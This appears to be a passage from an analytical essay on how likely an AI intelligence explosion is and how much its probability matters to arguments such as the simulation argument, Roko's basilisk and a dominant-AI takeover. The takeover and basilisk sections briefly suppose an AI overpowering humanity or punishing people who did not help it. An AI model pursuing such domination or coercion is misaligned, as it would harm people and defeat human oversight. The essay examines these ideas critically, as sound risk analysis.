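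Defenders reply that the prior should not be very low, because recursive self-improvement could cause such growth. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems do all the research, the automated workforce would grow a hundredfold over months or years, even at today's pace of efficiency gains. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much, doubling about every ten and a half years. If the research workforce could grow so much faster than before, unusually fast progress would be less surprising.

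But naming a cause for the acceleration is better evidence that takeoff will happen than that the growth will last. Von Foerster also named a cause for the acceleration in world population, and his hyperbola still failed to predict later growth.

Defenders can also point to earlier jumps in growth rates as precedents. In Hanson's history of world output, the economy moved to a much faster exponential with farming and again with industry. Anyone judging by the growth rates of farming societies would have wrongly dismissed industrial growth as implausibly fast. Still, two jumps in roughly 10,000 years suggest about a 2 percent chance per century, which doesn't by itself justify a high prior for one in our lifetime.

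How extraordinary the claim is also depends on which quantity is supposed to grow. Processing power has already grown exponentially through six orders of magnitude, so another three would be nothing new. Thorstad's objection is much stronger when the claim is about intelligence.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed a large sample of machine-learning researchers. According to Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, 53 percent of respondents thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50 percent likely. The average estimate could be anywhere from about 27 percent, if the majority all answered 50 percent and everyone else answered zero, to about 76 percent, if the majority all answered 100 percent and everyone else answered just under 50 percent.

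The survey defined an explosion as a feedback loop in which AI does most research and development and, within five years, technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast. If capability had been doubling every year, a tenfold pace would multiply it by a thousand in one year, but by less than six if the new pace lasted only three months. A researcher could therefore be certain of such an explosion and still doubt that growth would last long enough to multiply capability by a thousand.

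Interviews give a better idea of the reasons behind such answers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Some had published on self-improving AI, and ten came through personal contacts and recommendations, so the group had probably thought about the subject more than most researchers.

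The interviewers asked whether participants expected an intelligence explosion and which parts they doubted, but did not ask for a probability. They also used two definitions, one describing "exponential growth" in capabilities and the other "explosive growth" beyond our comprehension. In both, each generation of AI arrives faster than the last and is a bigger improvement, which would make growth faster than exponential.

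Twenty participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Sixteen expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. At least eleven therefore did both, so the number who worry about an explosion is a poor guide to how many expect one. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

Most company researchers saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. One company researcher said that people in the laboratories had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. Participants also said that believers tend to leave universities for the laboratories. If so, agreement within a company partly reflects who joins it, and should count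 for less than the same number of independent judgements. Academic doubt has a similar weakness, as one participant said that raising the subject at a university can get a researcher "derided".

Forecasts of when AI will match human intelligence don't give the probability that it will grow exponentially afterwards. Thorstad cites a survey of top-cited AI researchers that Müller and Bostrom published in 2016. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of human-level intelligence by 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2070. These answers are at least ten years old, and a respondent who expected human-level AI in 2050 could have expected either a thousandfold rise in the two years after that or a plateau.

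The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* describes what happens after takeoff. As Field and colleagues summarised it for their participants, AI systems begin 2027 doing research under human direction and learn within the year to improve themselves far beyond human abilities. But each detail added to a scenario makes the whole story less probable. A scenario can show how a fast takeoff might happen, but not how likely one is.

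Other statements are endorsements. Chan and colleagues' paper of September 2026 has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They argue that an explosion is possible on the present evidence, which they call preliminary and sometimes mixed, and that the high stakes justify preparing for one. In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) first writes that they say self-improving models "will create" an explosion, and later that they consider one far from certain. The second account is closer to the paper, which mostly uses "could".

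In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the letter implies the companies are close to fully automating this research. That is a claim about takeoff, and the number of signatures doesn't show how many colleagues disagree. A year earlier, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the same subject. The workshop report notes that some observers regard AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. METR's later findings at Anthropic make that view harder to hold, but they don't show how long any acceleration will last.

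### Multiplying the claims

An author who needs a probability for the whole premise can build one from its four claims. The figures in this example are invented to illustrate the method. Suppose someone gives

- a probability of 0.5 to a takeoff by 2050;
- 0.6 to exponential or faster growth in capability, given a takeoff;
- 0.4 to growth through three orders of magnitude, given a takeoff and exponential growth.

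The product of the first three probabilities is 0.12. If the fourth claim, that the growth leads to a break in human history, has a probability of 0.75 given the other three, the whole premise has a probability of 0.09. This may surprise someone who finds each claim fairly plausible.

Each factor after the first must be conditional on the earlier claims being true. Without that condition, exponential growth after a takeoff has a probability of 0.3 in this example, because there may be no takeoff, and growth through three orders of magnitude has a probability of 0.12. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.3 and 0.12 gives 0.018, less than a sixth of the correct 0.12, because it counts the doubt about takeoff three times.

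A subtler mistake is to imagine a takeoff without considering what else we could infer from it. Suppose we think the returns to AI research are equally likely to fall slowly or quickly as progress continues. The first two columns of figures in the table give invented probabilities for each case.

| Claim | If returns fall slowly | If returns fall quickly | Average of the two | Correct conditional probability |
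|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exponential growth, given takeoff | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| Three orders of magnitude, given both | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| All three | 0.504 | 0.006 | 0.12 | 0.255 |

The averages are still 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, but the right answer is now more than twice as high. A takeoff is four times as likely if returns fall slowly, so if one occurs, the probability that returns fall slowly rises from 50 to 80 percent. That also makes rapid growth afterwards more likely. An author who estimates each factor using only today's uncertainty will therefore get too low a product.

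### How a longer list lowers the product

Dividing an argument into many steps can make its conclusion look improbable. Ten steps with a probability of 0.8 each give a product of 0.11. If the true figure for each step were 0.98, the product would be 0.82. Few people write 0.98 for a claim about the future because it sounds overconfident, but writing 0.8 for all ten steps implies 89% confidence that the conclusion is false.

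A list of conditions can also leave out alternative routes. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) divides a catastrophic fast takeoff into six conditions, but allows that a superintelligent system could either have the knowledge it needs from the start or acquire it within a couple of weeks. Suppose the first route has a probability of 0.3, and the second has a probability of 0.4 if the first fails. The probability that the system gets the knowledge is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.58. A critic who considers only rapid learning would use 0.4.

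Listing too few steps can make a conclusion seem too likely. "AI will improve itself, so it will become superintelligent" looks like a single step, and a reader who gives it a probability of 0.7 may not have considered how long the improvement would last or what bottlenecks could slow it. One check is to estimate the conclusion directly as well as step by step. If the direct estimate is 0.4 and the product of the steps is 0.02, at least one is wrong, and finding out why may reveal a route to the conclusion that the steps left out, or a hidden assumption.

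### What each argument takes from the premise

Even a careful estimate of the premise's probability is useful only for an argument that relies on every part of the premise. The table shows what each of the four arguments discussed earlier assumes about how powerful AI becomes, how fast it grows and whether that power is concentrated in one system.

| Argument | Level | Speed | Concentration | Other premises |
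|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation argument | Enough processing power to simulate human history many times | Any | None | Simulated people are conscious, and enough civilizations choose to create them |
| Pereira's anthropic argument | Superintelligent minds that account for most consciousness | Any | None | AI is conscious, and we should reason as random members of all conscious minds |
| Roko's basilisk | Enough power to punish people of our time | Fast enough to find them alive, or to copy them while records survive | One AI without strong rivals | The AI gains from punishing, and people can foresee its policy |
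| Dominant AI | Enough capability to overpower everyone else | Fast enough to outrun copying and resistance | One leader that keeps its advantage | Capability brings power, and the AI's goals conflict with ours |

Multiplying the probability of the simulation argument's conclusion by 0.12 would be a mistake, because the argument works just as well if processing power grows slowly. Pereira's argument is unusual because it concludes that superintelligent AI will probably never exist, so a high probability for the premise counts against the conclusion.

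The dominant-AI argument depends much more on the premise, but not completely. Suppose the probability that one AI comes to dominate is 0.3 if capability grows exponentially through three orders of magnitude, and 0.05 if it does not. An AI might dominate without that growth by finding a flaw that all its rivals' computers share. If the premise has a probability of 0.12, the total is 0.12 × 0.3 + 0.88 × 0.05, or 0.08. More than half of this comes from cases without the growth, so refuting the growth claims would lower the probability of a dominant AI only from 0.08 to 0.05.

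Luuk gives a reason to keep the first of these figures low when an AI has to invent new physical technology. In his simulations, a more intelligent agent is better at choosing which idea to test, but each test takes just as long. An agent that identifies the best idea 90 percent of the time is at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10 percent of the time. Even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were fast. These results depend on the assumption that intelligence never shortens a test, and they offer little reassurance about an AI that can do everything it needs with software.

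The growth premise hardly matters to the basilisk argument. Suppose that, given the growth, the probability that a single AI has no rivals is 0.3, and the probability that it both gains from punishing people and has a policy they can foresee is one in a thousand. Multiplying these by the 0.12 probability of the growth gives about one in 28,000. If the growth were certain, the result would still be only about one in 3,300.

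### Tiny probabilities and unlimited stakes

A defender of the basilisk may answer that a one in 28,000 chance is still too high to ignore when the punishment is endless. Decision theorists usually weigh an outcome by multiplying its probability by its value. If the value has no limit, the outcome outweighs every ordinary concern at any probability above zero.

Evidence stops mattering if an advocate can always offset a lower probability by raising the stakes. Suppose someone claims that a donation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10²⁰ future lives. The expected gain is 100 million lives, more than almost any charity could offer. If a critic shows that the chance is really one in 10²⁴, the expected gain falls to a ten-thousandth of a life, but the advocate can restore it without any new evidence by imagining 10³² future lives instead.

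The same method also supports opposite actions. The donation might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing the disaster it is supposed to prevent, so the case for donating depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities. Nobody can tell whether a chance is 1.0 or 1.1 in a trillion, yet that difference would determine whether to expect good or harm from the donation. The basilisk argument has the same problem, since a rival AI could punish people for helping the basilisk.

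One response is to ignore every probability below some threshold, but small risks add up when they are repeated. Someone who takes a one-in-a-million risk of disaster a million times has a 63 percent chance of disaster. Another response is to cap how good or bad any outcome can count as being. The cap is hard to justify, but it prevents a sufficiently small probability from outweighing everything else.

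These objections do not apply to modest probabilities. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a $100 billion loss, and a $1 billion precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would save $2.5 billion on average, so it is worth buying. If the chance were 0.5 percent, it would save $250 million on average and cost too much. The decision depends on the probability, which people can debate using evidence, and nobody has to assume an infinite stake.

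The better defence of taking the premise seriously at a probability of around 0.1 is that the stakes are high and preparation takes time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and with it new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies. A century of progress in five years would be a twentyfold speed-up, which is enormous but finite. Chan and colleagues add that laws and institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

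Whether a modest probability justifies an action depends on how much the action would sacrifice. Requiring companies to report how far AI has automated their research would burden them little, and the reports would be useful even if progress stayed slow. Halting the research would delay medical cures and other benefits, so it needs a higher probability or a clearer danger. Thorstad notes that belief in the singularity hypothesis has already helped shift charitable money from global health to preventing existential catastrophe. A donor with a fixed budget can reasonably choose differently between the two if the probability is 0.1 rather than 0.001.
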